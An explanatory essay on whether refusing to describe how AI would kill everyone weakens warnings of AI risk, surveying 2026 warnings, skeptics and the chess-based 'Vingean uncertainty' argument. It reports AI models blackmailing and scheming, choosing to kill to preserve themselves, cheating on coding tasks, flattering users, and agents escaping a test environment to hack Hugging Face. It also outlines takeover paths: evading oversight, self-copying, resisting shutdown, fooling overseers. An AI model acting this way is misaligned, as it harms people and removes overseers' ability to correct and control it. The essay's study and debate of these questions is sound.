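# Does declining to say how AI would kill everyone weaken the case for AI risk?

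## Why people ask how exactly AI would kill everyone

Some people who build artificial intelligence, and some who study its risks, think a future AI system could kill everyone or take control of the world from humans. Listeners often ask how exactly it would do so. This *demand for specifics* is a request to describe the *path*, the sequence of steps by which an AI would cause a catastrophe. The catastrophe itself is the *outcome*. Some of those who warn about AI describe a path and others decline to, and people disagree about whether declining is a reason to doubt the warning or only makes it harder to convince people.

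### The warnings of September 2026

The question reached a mass audience in September 2026. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of racing toward AI that improves itself.

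Two of Anthropic's research leads backed Coxon in public. Axios, an American news site, collected the posts in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (the effort to make an AI's goals match what its makers intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads research on supervising very capable AI, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years, and that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

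The most widely repeated statements gave a probability and a date, with no explanation of how the deaths would happen. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, quoted Hubinger as adding that the risk from present models is low and that he fears superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. That explains where the dangerous system would come from, but not what it would then do. In a note to readers, the Axios editors wrote that "these vague warnings are impossible to validate or appraise", and that members of Congress should know about them anyway.

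A companion Axios article, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, asked, "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" It described two broad paths, in which humans either weaponize extremely powerful AI, for instance by using it to make biological or chemical weapons, or lose control of it. A rogue system could evade oversight, copy itself, resist shutdown and attack infrastructure on a scale no one has seen. The article also noted that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society.

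General answers like these do not satisfy everyone who asks. In *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, a Chicago Sun-Times column, Steinberg wrote, "But how, exactly? What are the specifics?" He asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, which listed four categories of risk. In the first, an AI pursues a badly chosen goal and ends up "neutralizing" whatever stands in its way. Steinberg commented, "Again, how?"

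### The claim in steps

Stripped down, the claim that Coxon and Hubinger endorse has four steps.

1. Developers build an AI that is far more capable than people.
2. The AI's goals differ from ours.
3. The AI gains enough power to pursue those goals whether or not people object.
4. People die, or permanently lose control of their future.

A *superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. A *misaligned AI* is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Such an AI would not need to hate people to kill them. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer who is undecided about the risk, explained the view in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*. He wrote that the AI might kill people deliberately, to stop them interfering, or in passing, the way road builders pave over an anthill. Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal described a similar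 danger in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). In his worst case, models train themselves, learn to reject human commands, gain control of things like robots or swarms of drones, and conclude that they do not need humans to meet their objectives.

Someone who asks "how exactly" usually wants to know how a program running in a data center could gain control of laboratories, factories or weapons, and how that would end with everyone dead. The question is much less about whether anyone can build a superintelligence or whether it would be misaligned. A listener may grant that a misaligned superintelligence is coming but see no way for it to get much done in a world of courts, protesters and locked doors. Another could accept a detailed and frightening path and still think that no AI would ever want to take it. So even a perfect answer shows only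 that an AI *could* kill everyone. Whether it *would* depends on its goals, which are the subject of separate arguments.

The weaponization path in the Axios article does not fit the four steps, because a human wants to kill and the AI may be doing exactly what its user told it to. The dispute over unspecified paths is mostly about loss of control, where there is no human enemy whose plans could be studied.

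How much a speaker has to explain also depends on the outcome they predict. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board the day after Coxon's post. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die" as a result. This is a weaker claim than extinction and needs a less thorough explanation, since nobody has to say what happens to the last survivors. Goedecke thinks the difference matters little in practice, because a person who expected AI to kill 99% of humanity would want the same policies as one who expected it to kill everybody. That seems right about policy, but a speaker who says AI would kill everyone still has to defend that claim when challenged.

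### Three requests in the same words

People who ask how exactly AI would kill everyone may want to know whether any path exists, which path is most likely, or what they could check or block. An answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered, and much of the arguing comes from a speaker answering a question the listener didn't ask.

**Is any path possible?** A skeptical researcher at RAND, an American policy research organization, described in Scientific American how a team there studied whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, biological pathogens or climate change. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, and counted only complete extinction as success. They did not think AI could do this with nuclear weapons. Overall, they judged extinction very hard to bring about but did not rule it out.

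This request is the easiest to meet, because one workable path is enough. It is also hard to turn into a refutation. If a team examines three threats and finds none of them workable, whoever issued the warning can always reply that the danger lies in a fourth.

**Which path is most likely?** Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, addressed this question in the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, published later in September. Walsh ordered five scenarios roughly from vaguest to most precise, and argued that the more precise ones are also more probable. The first was "We'll never know", the idea that only a superintelligence could predict what a superintelligence would do. The second was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns all available matter into paperclips. Goedecke also ranked scenarios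 by plausibility, with an engineered pathogen first, followed by nuclear war.

Rankings like these rest on judgment. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction at between 10% and 20%, and told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". A person can rank paths without knowing their total probability, but the ranking draws on the same kind of intuition. Walsh's order also depends on the main point in dispute, which is whether humans have already thought of the likeliest method. Many people decline to name a path because they think no one has, and they would move the bottom entry on Walsh's list to the top.

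Journalists tend to ask for something that people could check or block. In *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, Albergotti (2025) reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for the news site Semafor. He found it thought-provoking but remained unconvinced, partly because "there's really no way to disprove it".

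A year later, the complaint about Coxon was more about action. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, called his post vague and said it lacked projects that someone could shut down, emails or screenshots showing that executives had ignored danger signs, proposals for legislation, and the names of leaders who should resign. She quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Coxon could have explained in full how a superintelligence would kill everyone and still provided almost nothing on Forlini's list. She wanted evidence about how two companies behave, and critics who treat its absence as a failure to say how AI would kill people are confusing two different gaps.

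Cal Newport, a computer scientist, doubts that the AI agents now in use can become superintelligent on their own. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he tried to supply the missing target, arguing that Hubinger must be talking only about agents that have hacking tools and few safety checks and that run for days without supervision. Companies could stop building those, he wrote, at almost no cost to their revenue. His proposal shows that a person can name something to block without describing a path to extinction. But it only partly addresses Hubinger's stated worry, which was superintelligence arising from self-improvement. A ban on unsupervised hacking agents might leave much of that process running.

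### Four ways of replying

Those who warn of catastrophe have given four main replies to the demand for specifics.

- The path is unknowable although the outcome is not, much as a beginner facing a chess grandmaster can foresee the loss without foreseeing the moves.
- The details are dangerous, because a convincing path would be an *infohazard*, meaning true information whose spread could cause harm or help someone cause it.
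- Here is a minimum, or *lower-bound example*: a path offered to show that at least one exists, with the claim that a superintelligence would find a better one.
- Here is a full scenario, written out from something like the present day to the end.

One person may use several of these. Coxon's post described no path, but in a CNN interview soon afterwards, summarized in i24NEWS's *A senior AI researcher who resigned warns*, he spoke of autonomous agents breaching critical infrastructure and producing biological weapons. He also said that current models are not intelligent enough to cause extinction. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* reports that he told Wired he admired "AI 2027" and "AI 2040", two fully written-out scenarios. Goedecke defends the people who give these warnings, crediting them with more than two decades of spelling out what they believe and why. Some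 people do describe a path, then, and the criticism holds only for particular people who leave it out, often when speaking to their largest audiences.

### What a credibility cost would look like

A speaker who doesn't say how AI would kill everyone may suffer a *credibility loss*, meaning that listeners believe the warning less, or give it less attention, than if the speaker had described a path. Forlini made a similar charge about a different gap. She wrote that some change might already have followed if Coxon had been more specific, but the specifics she wanted were evidence about the companies and proposals to act on. The size of a credibility loss depends on how listeners react, whether or not the missing path gives them good reason to doubt the warning.

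The definition depends on how readers would have responded to a specific path, so any harm to the case from omitting one is hard to observe. A reader who dismisses a warning as vague might still have dismissed it if it had described a path. Steinberg received a list of categories and asked for more detail, but nobody knows whether more detail would have persuaded him. People are also poor judges of what would have changed their minds.

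A warning can evidently win enormous attention without saying how AI would kill everyone. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reported that Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Within roughly two days of the post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024, which Lichtenberg calls nearly identical, drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in its first 48 hours. But comparing the three posts doesn't show what effect leaving out the explanation had, because the lines Lichtenberg quotes from Leike and Sharma are no more specific than Coxon's. The setting had changed by September 2026, when most Americans opposed having a data center built near them and OpenAI's agents had recently escaped a test environment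 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Lichtenberg brings in the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep repeating it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so we can't tell from a count of views how many viewers were convinced, or by what.

Better evidence would come from an experiment in which similar people hear the same warning from the same speaker, but only some are told a specific way AI could kill everyone. The experiment would measure belief and attention separately. If the people given an example believed the warning more or listened longer, the difference would be the credibility the speaker loses by not giving one. An example could also make people believe the warning less, because a listener who might have accepted a general warning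 could find a flaw in the example and reject the warning too.

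## The skeptics: without a path there is nothing to assess

Skeptics say listeners are right to turn away from a warning that doesn't say how AI would kill everyone, because it gives them nothing to evaluate. Different skeptics mean different things by "nothing to evaluate."

### No predictions about today's systems

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that nobody can test the best-known case for AI catastrophe. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and they begin by acknowledging that their critics expect their work to destroy the world. They criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which they summarize as the theory that AIs trained with methods like today's will end up with preferences very unlike ours and, once they are more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

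Barnett and colleagues ask what the theory predicts about the AIs that come before a superintelligence. They say it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof, but if the theory predicts nothing about earlier systems, they write, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They also think the evidence so far counts against the theory, since millions of people use AIs every day in situations that never appeared in the training data, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone.

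Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it until it produced friendly text. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings in homemade cookies. They say the cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but that this is implausible without specific evidence. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we have long experience of coworkers and nobody trained this one to seem generous. An AI too weak to win would also have little reason to plot, so the absence of visible plots among current chatbots doesn't count heavily against the theory.

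Nearly all of this concerns AIs' goals, so describing a path would not help. Yudkowsky and Soares did describe one. A third of their book's three-part structure is a story about a fictional AI named Sable. Barnett and colleagues count the story against the book because they had expected evidence rather than fiction.

The best reply is that earlier systems do provide evidence. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehavior that they think their theory predicts. For instance, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed, and in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, and an update made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic. Yudkowsky and Soares say these cases fit a theory of "alien drives" and contradict the view that it is easy to make AIs nice.

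Barnett and colleagues respond that everything on the list is distinctly human, and also rare. But people have blackmailed, cheated, flattered and killed to save themselves, so a theory of "human drives" can explain almost any misbehavior too. The list is evidence against the claim that making AIs nice is easy, but it doesn't show whether their drives are alien. That may matter less than either side suggests, since a superintelligence with the motives of a human tyrant would be dangerous enough. To test either theory, someone would have to predict which kinds of misbehavior will become more common as models improve. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares have a poor record of prediction, because they foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make them act friendly.

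This argument supports asking for something to check. A described path would only partly provide that, because only its early stages could be checked. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which showed that AI agents can escape confinement, an early stage of many imagined takeovers. The incident does not show whether any AI would want to go on to the later stages.

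### What defenders need to know

Some critics accept that AI could cause a catastrophe but complain that the usual warnings don't help anyone prevent it. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) write that AI safety researchers mostly describe loss of control in vague and a priori terms, reasoning more from general principles than from evidence. Such researchers show that a catastrophe is conceivable but don't provide "action-relevant guidance". Dubber and Lazar argue that a government that hears only this could conclude that it can wait for clearer signs. They cite a warning by Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and his colleagues that a misaligned superintelligence could clash with human interests. The warning does not specify how the AI would turn its bad objectives into large-scale damage.

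Defenders have limited money and time, so they need to know which paths are easiest. If the easiest path is an engineered disease, a government should pay for disease monitoring and faster vaccine production. If it is an attack on the power grid, the same money would be better spent on equipment that people can operate by hand. The easiest paths also matter most because the least capable AI could take them, and that AI will arrive first, leaving less time to prepare. An unranked list of every conceivable danger doesn't help defenders set these priorities. The usefulness argument therefore supports asking for both the most likely path and something to block.

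Dubber and Lazar then describe their own path, in which a state builds an autonomous cyber weapon and loses control of it. They think states will want such weapons because threatening another country's infrastructure is a powerful means of coercion. A small country without nuclear weapons might also want a system that retaliates even after an attack has destroyed its government. Runaway software can copy itself and, unlike a runaway robot tank, needs no fuel or ammunition. None of this requires superintelligence, and Dubber and Lazar expect the problem to arrive long before superintelligence does. Based on this path, they propose keeping these agents away from rogue actors, developing defenses against AI attackers, and giving essential services backups that do not depend on computers.

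Dubber and Lazar also consider a smaller disaster than human extinction. They take their definition of a catastrophe from the legal scholar Richard Posner, and the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami falls at its lower end. A long failure of power and water could kill a huge number of people, but extinction would require further steps that they do not describe. They can be so concrete partly because they chose a weaker AI and a smaller disaster. A government could adopt all their proposals and still do almost nothing to address Hubinger's worry about superintelligence.

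Those who warn about superintelligence can reply that governments can control what companies build before any path begins. Legislators have already started, without waiting for an agreed path. Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, points to California's Senate Bill 53, a bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. All three address loss of control and include duties for developers to assess and reduce the threat. But developers may still need one or more paths in mind to carry out these assessments, because they have to decide which abilities to test for. Someone who tests a model for hacking skill, for example, has already assumed something about how a catastrophe would begin.

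### Chances to stop it

A third group of skeptics thinks that any path would give people chances to interrupt it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument and reconstructs it from articles and interviews. Proponents grant, at least for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence might one day exist and have goals that conflict with ours.

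The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that one can always imagine a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof computer, and that the way to deal with it is "don't build one". The AI researcher Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and computer chips, and so would try to preserve us. They said it could do without us only in a fully automated economy, which they considered a long way off. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice if an AI tried to exterminate them, and whether they wouldn't then turn the computers off. He has since said that AI poses an existential risk, mostly through malicious use.

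Swoboda and colleagues put the argument into premises. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints, and at each checkpoint people have an opportunity to intervene. Therefore people are able to prevent the catastrophe. The checkpoints are decisions about whether to:

- build a superintelligence at all
- give up control of the resources it needs to run
- automate the whole economy
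- let it have access to weapons of mass destruction
- shut it down once it becomes a threat.

The argument is attractive because an AI would rarely get past several independent checkpoints. If people had an even chance of stopping it at each of five, it would get past them all only about 3% of the time. But the chances are probably not independent. An AI that can fool its overseers at one checkpoint can probably fool them at the next, and a government that gives way to commercial pressure once is likely to do it again. In the extreme case, where the same weakness determines the outcome at every checkpoint, five offer no more protection than one.

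Swoboda and colleagues find the argument unconvincing for every checkpoint that comes after a superintelligence exists. By definition, such an AI would plan and persuade far better than people do. They suggest it could make its own money in financial markets, sway public opinion, break into networks, and keep copies of itself in many places in case someone tried to shut it down. Much of this depends on how far intelligence brings power in the physical world, which is disputed. Swoboda and colleagues also had to sketch pieces of a path in order to answer, because the skeptic asks to be shown that some path past every checkpoint is possible, and repeating that the AI would be very clever would not show that.

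They think the argument is stronger when applied to the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all. Even there, it works only if people recognize that they are about to build something dangerous and then cooperate to forbid it, and neither is assured. New models have shown abilities that researchers had trouble predicting, and the tools for looking inside a model can produce plausible but misleading explanations. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and employs Uuk, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined. Even if the argument works, it shows only that people *can* prevent a catastrophe. Pinker's advice is sound, but several companies are trying to build superintelligence anyway.

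Barnett and colleagues defend a more gradual version of the same idea. They place Microsoft between a powerless agent and one that could conquer the world, since nobody could easily shut the company down and it could not easily take over. They argue that AIs will pass through that middle range too, and that people can watch for problems and correct them during that period. They say this is how language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

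Yudkowsky and Soares reply that engineers have to do their work on an AI too weak to kill everyone, and that the result must then hold, on the first try, in one that is strong enough. Slow progress gives engineers more practice but does not remove that transition. The disagreement is over whether the practice would prepare them for it. Working on moderately capable AIs would teach engineers what they need to know if those AIs fail in the same ways a superintelligence would, but would mislead them if the AIs behave well only while they are too weak to do otherwise.

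### Cowen's demand for a model

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, wants those who warn about AI to meet the standards that scientists apply to other dangers. He discussed the subject on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) reproduced the program's summary, according to which the worriers need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom because of an uncertain risk. A forum post, *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, quotes him describing his call to well-informed people for a mathematical model of how the world is supposed to end. He said COVID and climate change have many such models, which people can dislike but can also examine and test against data. After some 20 years of serious discussion of AI risk, he concluded, "there isn't a single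 model done".

A model of this kind would be an abstract path that needn't name a weapon but would have to list the stages, show how each depends on the others, and specify which measurements would prove it wrong. An epidemiologist, for example, assumes that new infections depend on how often infected people meet people who can still catch the disease, and can compare the forecast with case counts within weeks. Cowen is asking mainly for something to check. He does not appear to doubt that AI will be powerful, since the Cato Institute lists him among the signers of a statement that AI may become radically more powerful over ten years.

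Parts of what Cowen wants already existed. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had published a quantitative model of when very capable AI might arrive, and another researcher, Tom Davidson, had modeled how fast it might then improve. Neither model comes close to describing how the world would end. The writer Rohit Krishnan had proposed a version, for AI risk, of the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy by multiplying a string of factors. The blog post *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023) recommended Krishnan's version in response to an earlier challenge from Cowen, a post titled "Model this!" about a paper on AI and natural selection. A formula like Krishnan's lets a critic see which factor to attack. But people have to guess at most of the factors, so it can't be compared with data as Cowen requires.

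A full model may be too hard to build whether or not the danger is real. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), which takes no side on how likely extinction is, sets out conditions that a model must meet to be informative about the risk. Some models fail because no outcome in them represents human extinction. A model that met all the conditions might be so complicated that rigorous evaluation would be "exceedingly difficult", although researchers could study smaller parts of the question separately. Cowen's comparison also leaves out dangers that people take seriously with only a partial model. Physicists can calculate the effects of a nuclear explosion, but no equation gives the chance that a president will order a launch. That is a good reason not to dismiss AI risk for lack of a model, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to accept a particular estimate, such as a 50% chance of extinction.

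### Thorstad on inscrutable risks

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, objects to the way concern has moved toward the dangers that are hardest to study. He calls this "regression to the inscrutable" and mainly criticizes effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. In *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, he said that researchers have studied asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war and found that none is likely to kill everyone. Some people then conclude, he said, that the danger must lie in future biotechnology or AI, where there is little evidence either way.

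Pierson objected that this might be reasonable. If we have examined the other threats and found them small, whatever risk remains must come from the ones we can't examine. Thorstad agreed that this shows where any remaining risk would be, but said it gives us no reason to think that risk is large.

Suppose there are ten independent threats, each with a 1% chance of ending humanity this century, for a total risk of nearly 10%. Researchers then rule out every threat except AI. AI now accounts for all the remaining risk, but its own chance is still 1%, so the total has fallen to 1%. But if we knew from the start that exactly one of the ten would end humanity, ruling out the other nine would make it certain that AI was the one. Thorstad complains that people reason as if they knew this when they don't. He would also lower the figure for AI, because alarming claims about the other threats have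 held up so badly under examination.

His argument supports the request for the most likely path. Proof that a single path is possible would hardly persuade him, because he already allows that very unlikely things are possible. He also mentioned that the people governments pay to look 50 or 100 years ahead tend to avoid precise probabilities and use methods such as scenario planning, in which they describe several futures and prepare for them. By that standard, those who warn about AI should describe paths even when they can't say how likely each one is. He has found some of them unwilling to do this. When he pressed effective altruists for a detailed argument that a pandemic could cause extinction, they told him that the details were an information hazard.

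The strongest answer to Thorstad is that the worry about AI has its own argument and did not arise by ruling out other threats. An asteroid has no goals and doesn't react to what people do, so we learn very little about AI from finding that asteroids are unlikely to kill us. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a fuller version of the four-step claim about misaligned AI, which Thorstad restates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) as six claims about what will be true by 2070. Carlsmith adds that people will have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents, and that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. He also separates the claim that some misaligned agents will seek power over humans from the claim that the problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.

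Thorstad concentrates on the claim that misaligned AIs will seek power. Its defenders usually point out that power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad replies that money is useful for many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Carlsmith's argument depends on AIs seeking power so strongly, and with so little regard for the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad thinks the behavior in the usual examples falls far short of this. In one, researchers rewarded an agent for seeing few dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head.

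He also asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He asked whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is his weakest evidence, because Yudkowsky and Soares point out that companies train chatbots to say such things.

Thorstad could make all these objections without knowing how an AI would take over. Even when nobody describes a path, skeptics can therefore assess whether companies will build such agents, how hard alignment is and whether the agents would seek power. The missing path matters most in explaining how humanity would lose all its power once some AIs are seeking it.

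## The chess argument: predictable outcome, unpredictable path

Many people who warn about superintelligence think they don't need to explain how humanity would lose its power, because a person can often know who will win a contest without knowing how. Their usual example is a chess beginner who knows they will lose to a strong player but can't predict the moves.

### Kasparov and the drive to the airport

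Yudkowsky set out the argument in two blog posts in October 2008. In the first, *Expected Creative Surprises*, he pointed out that if he could predict exactly where a better chess player would move, he could make those moves himself and be at least as good. A weaker player therefore can't fully predict a stronger one.

In the second, *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asked what it means to believe that the former world champion Garry Kasparov is better than some ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell their moves apart, so for either player he can only guess the move that looks best to him. His belief in Kasparov is a prediction that the game will end in one of the enormous number of positions in which Kasparov has won. A draw or a loss would count against it.

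He compared this to getting a lift to the airport from a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict the turns but would expect to reach the airport, even if the friend lived in another neighborhood and took a completely different route. To expect this, the passenger has to know that the friend wants to get there in time, plans competently and knows the city.

The idea later became known as *Vingean uncertainty*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge once tried to write about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected the story with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes how we become less sure what an agent will do, but more sure that it will get what it wants, as we come to think it is smarter. *Unpredictability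 of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presented the unpredictability of a smarter agent's actions as a formal impossibility result. A warning about extinction depends on confidence that the agent will get what it wants, which doesn't follow from its actions being unpredictable.

Some readers saw nothing special in this. One commented under a 2012 reposting of the second essay that nobody can predict a single coin toss, yet everyone can predict that many tosses will come out close to half heads, and a coin is not intelligent. Arbital's entry has a good answer. Suppose that in every position you write down how likely Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, is to make each legal move. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your forecast would be the same for both players on every turn, but you would still expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.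 When Deep Blue makes a surprising move, it has probably found something you missed, whereas a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

The odds for each coin toss are enough to work out the final result, but with Deep Blue you also need to know that it chooses its moves in order to win. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* compared this to a thermostat set to 20°C. We can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are inside. The comparison makes this kind of prediction less mysterious, but it also shows that the system must be powerful enough to reach its goal. If the heater is too small, the prediction fails on a very cold night, however well the thermostat works.

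### Stockfish and the air conditioner

The chess player in the example is now often Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. The explainer *What is Vingean uncertainty?* describes how a reader could plan an opening, prepare replies to whatever Stockfish might do, and still almost certainly lose.

At the TED conference in 2023, the host asked Yudkowsky to describe one or two ways an AI could destroy humanity. He began by saying that nobody can predict exactly where a smarter chess program will move. If someone sent the plans for an air conditioner to people in the 11th century, he said, they might build it, but the cold air would still surprise them, because the machine relies on a relation between temperature and pressure that they hadn't discovered. He still named some broad possibilities, including extreme persuasiveness and new biological technology.

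The air conditioner example, unlike chess, involves rules that one side doesn't know. Both chess players know all the rules, and the loser could in principle have found the winning moves. A superintelligence might use laws of nature that no human knows, in which case we could not work out its path in advance, however clever we were. But the design sent back in time works because engineers had already spent generations testing and improving it, whereas a superintelligence with a completely new design might have to run the tests itself.

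Neither comparison explains why a person couldn't describe one possible path. A beginner who can't predict Stockfish's moves can still list several ways to lose, such as letting the king get trapped or failing to stop a pawn from becoming a queen. A chess teacher can demonstrate a forced win from a chosen position without claiming that Stockfish would play the same one. People who ask how exactly AI would kill everyone may want to know the likeliest path, whether any path exists, or what to block. Vingean uncertainty is a good reason to refuse only the first request, and people making the other two can reasonably expect more than a refusal.

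### What a chess rating predicts

Chess players can put a number on how much skill tells us about the result. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating based on past games. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. With equal ratings, *d* is 0 and the expected score is 0.5. An advantage of 400 points makes the power of ten equal to 0.1, so the stronger player should score 1/1.1, or about 0.91 per game. An advantage of 800 points raises this to 0.99. The formula contains nothing about openings or tactics and doesn't predict a single move.

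The second half of Vingean uncertainty is therefore true in chess, and anyone can check it against millions of games. It is true because players know what the opponent is trying to do, the rules are fixed, and the gap in skill has been measured over many earlier games of the same kind. Each of these conditions is harder to establish for a contest between an AI and humanity.

The chess argument depends on knowing that Kasparov wants to win. If someone had bribed him to lose, his skill would make a loss more certain. Likewise, a superintelligence that wanted people to flourish would very likely succeed, so the argument by itself predicts only that a superintelligence gets what it wants. To conclude that everyone dies, we need separate reasons to think that its goals are incompatible with our survival. Arbital's entry says that we can sometimes make predictions without knowing the exact goal.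 If we found a huge alien machine full of superconducting cables, we could guess that it was moving energy around efficiently without knowing what the energy was for. Yudkowsky's side thinks that power is similarly useful for nearly any goal, which Thorstad disputes.

Yudkowsky (2015) noted in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine every move a chess program might make but knows that it won't reach out and knock over the board. An AI that acts in the world has no such limit. This gives the smarter side more options, which strengthens the warning, but it also means that nobody knows whether the AI could win from its starting position. The Elo formula assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. With only a king, Stockfish can't beat even a beginner, because a lone king can't give checkmate.

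We can predict who will win at chess because we have seen many past games, but no AI has ever fought humanity for control of the world, so the closest precedents involve other species. In RNZ's *The good, the bad, and the apocalypse* (2025), Hinton says that anyone who wants to know what it's like not to be the most intelligent species should "ask a chicken". People do dominate chickens, and no chicken could have foreseen how. But our power over animals took a very long time to build up and owes a lot to what earlier generations passed on. Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) remarks that Newton was probably no smarter than Archimedes and simply had more predecessors to learn from. That weakens the idea that raw intelligence wins, although an AI would also begin with nearly everything people have ever written down.

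The remaining condition, a measured gap in skill, is the one on which 2026 brought the most new evidence.

### The gap in 2026

In mathematics the gap is now enormous. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely difficult problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares's fictional AI, Sable, can solve the Riemann hypothesis by the time its training ends. Kraus's review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), called the hypothesis arguably the most important unsolved problem in mathematics. An AI-assisted proof settled it in November 2026, less than a year after the review.

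AI now has mathematical ability that seemed like science fiction in 2025, and no AI has taken over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly reply that Sable also had secret aims and a chance to escape. Still, mathematical skill alone evidently isn't enough to judge how close an AI is to being able to take over.

In forecasting, there is hardly any gap between people and AI. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (December 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions about real events. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. AFP also reported, in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026), that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines.

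The results on AI persuasion are mixed. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026), a chatbot secretly argued against people's views on an economic policy for eight weeks and moved their opinion by the equivalent of only 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which it argued openly moved opinion by 21 points. A takeover that depended on manipulating people without their noticing would be more like the eight-week experiment.

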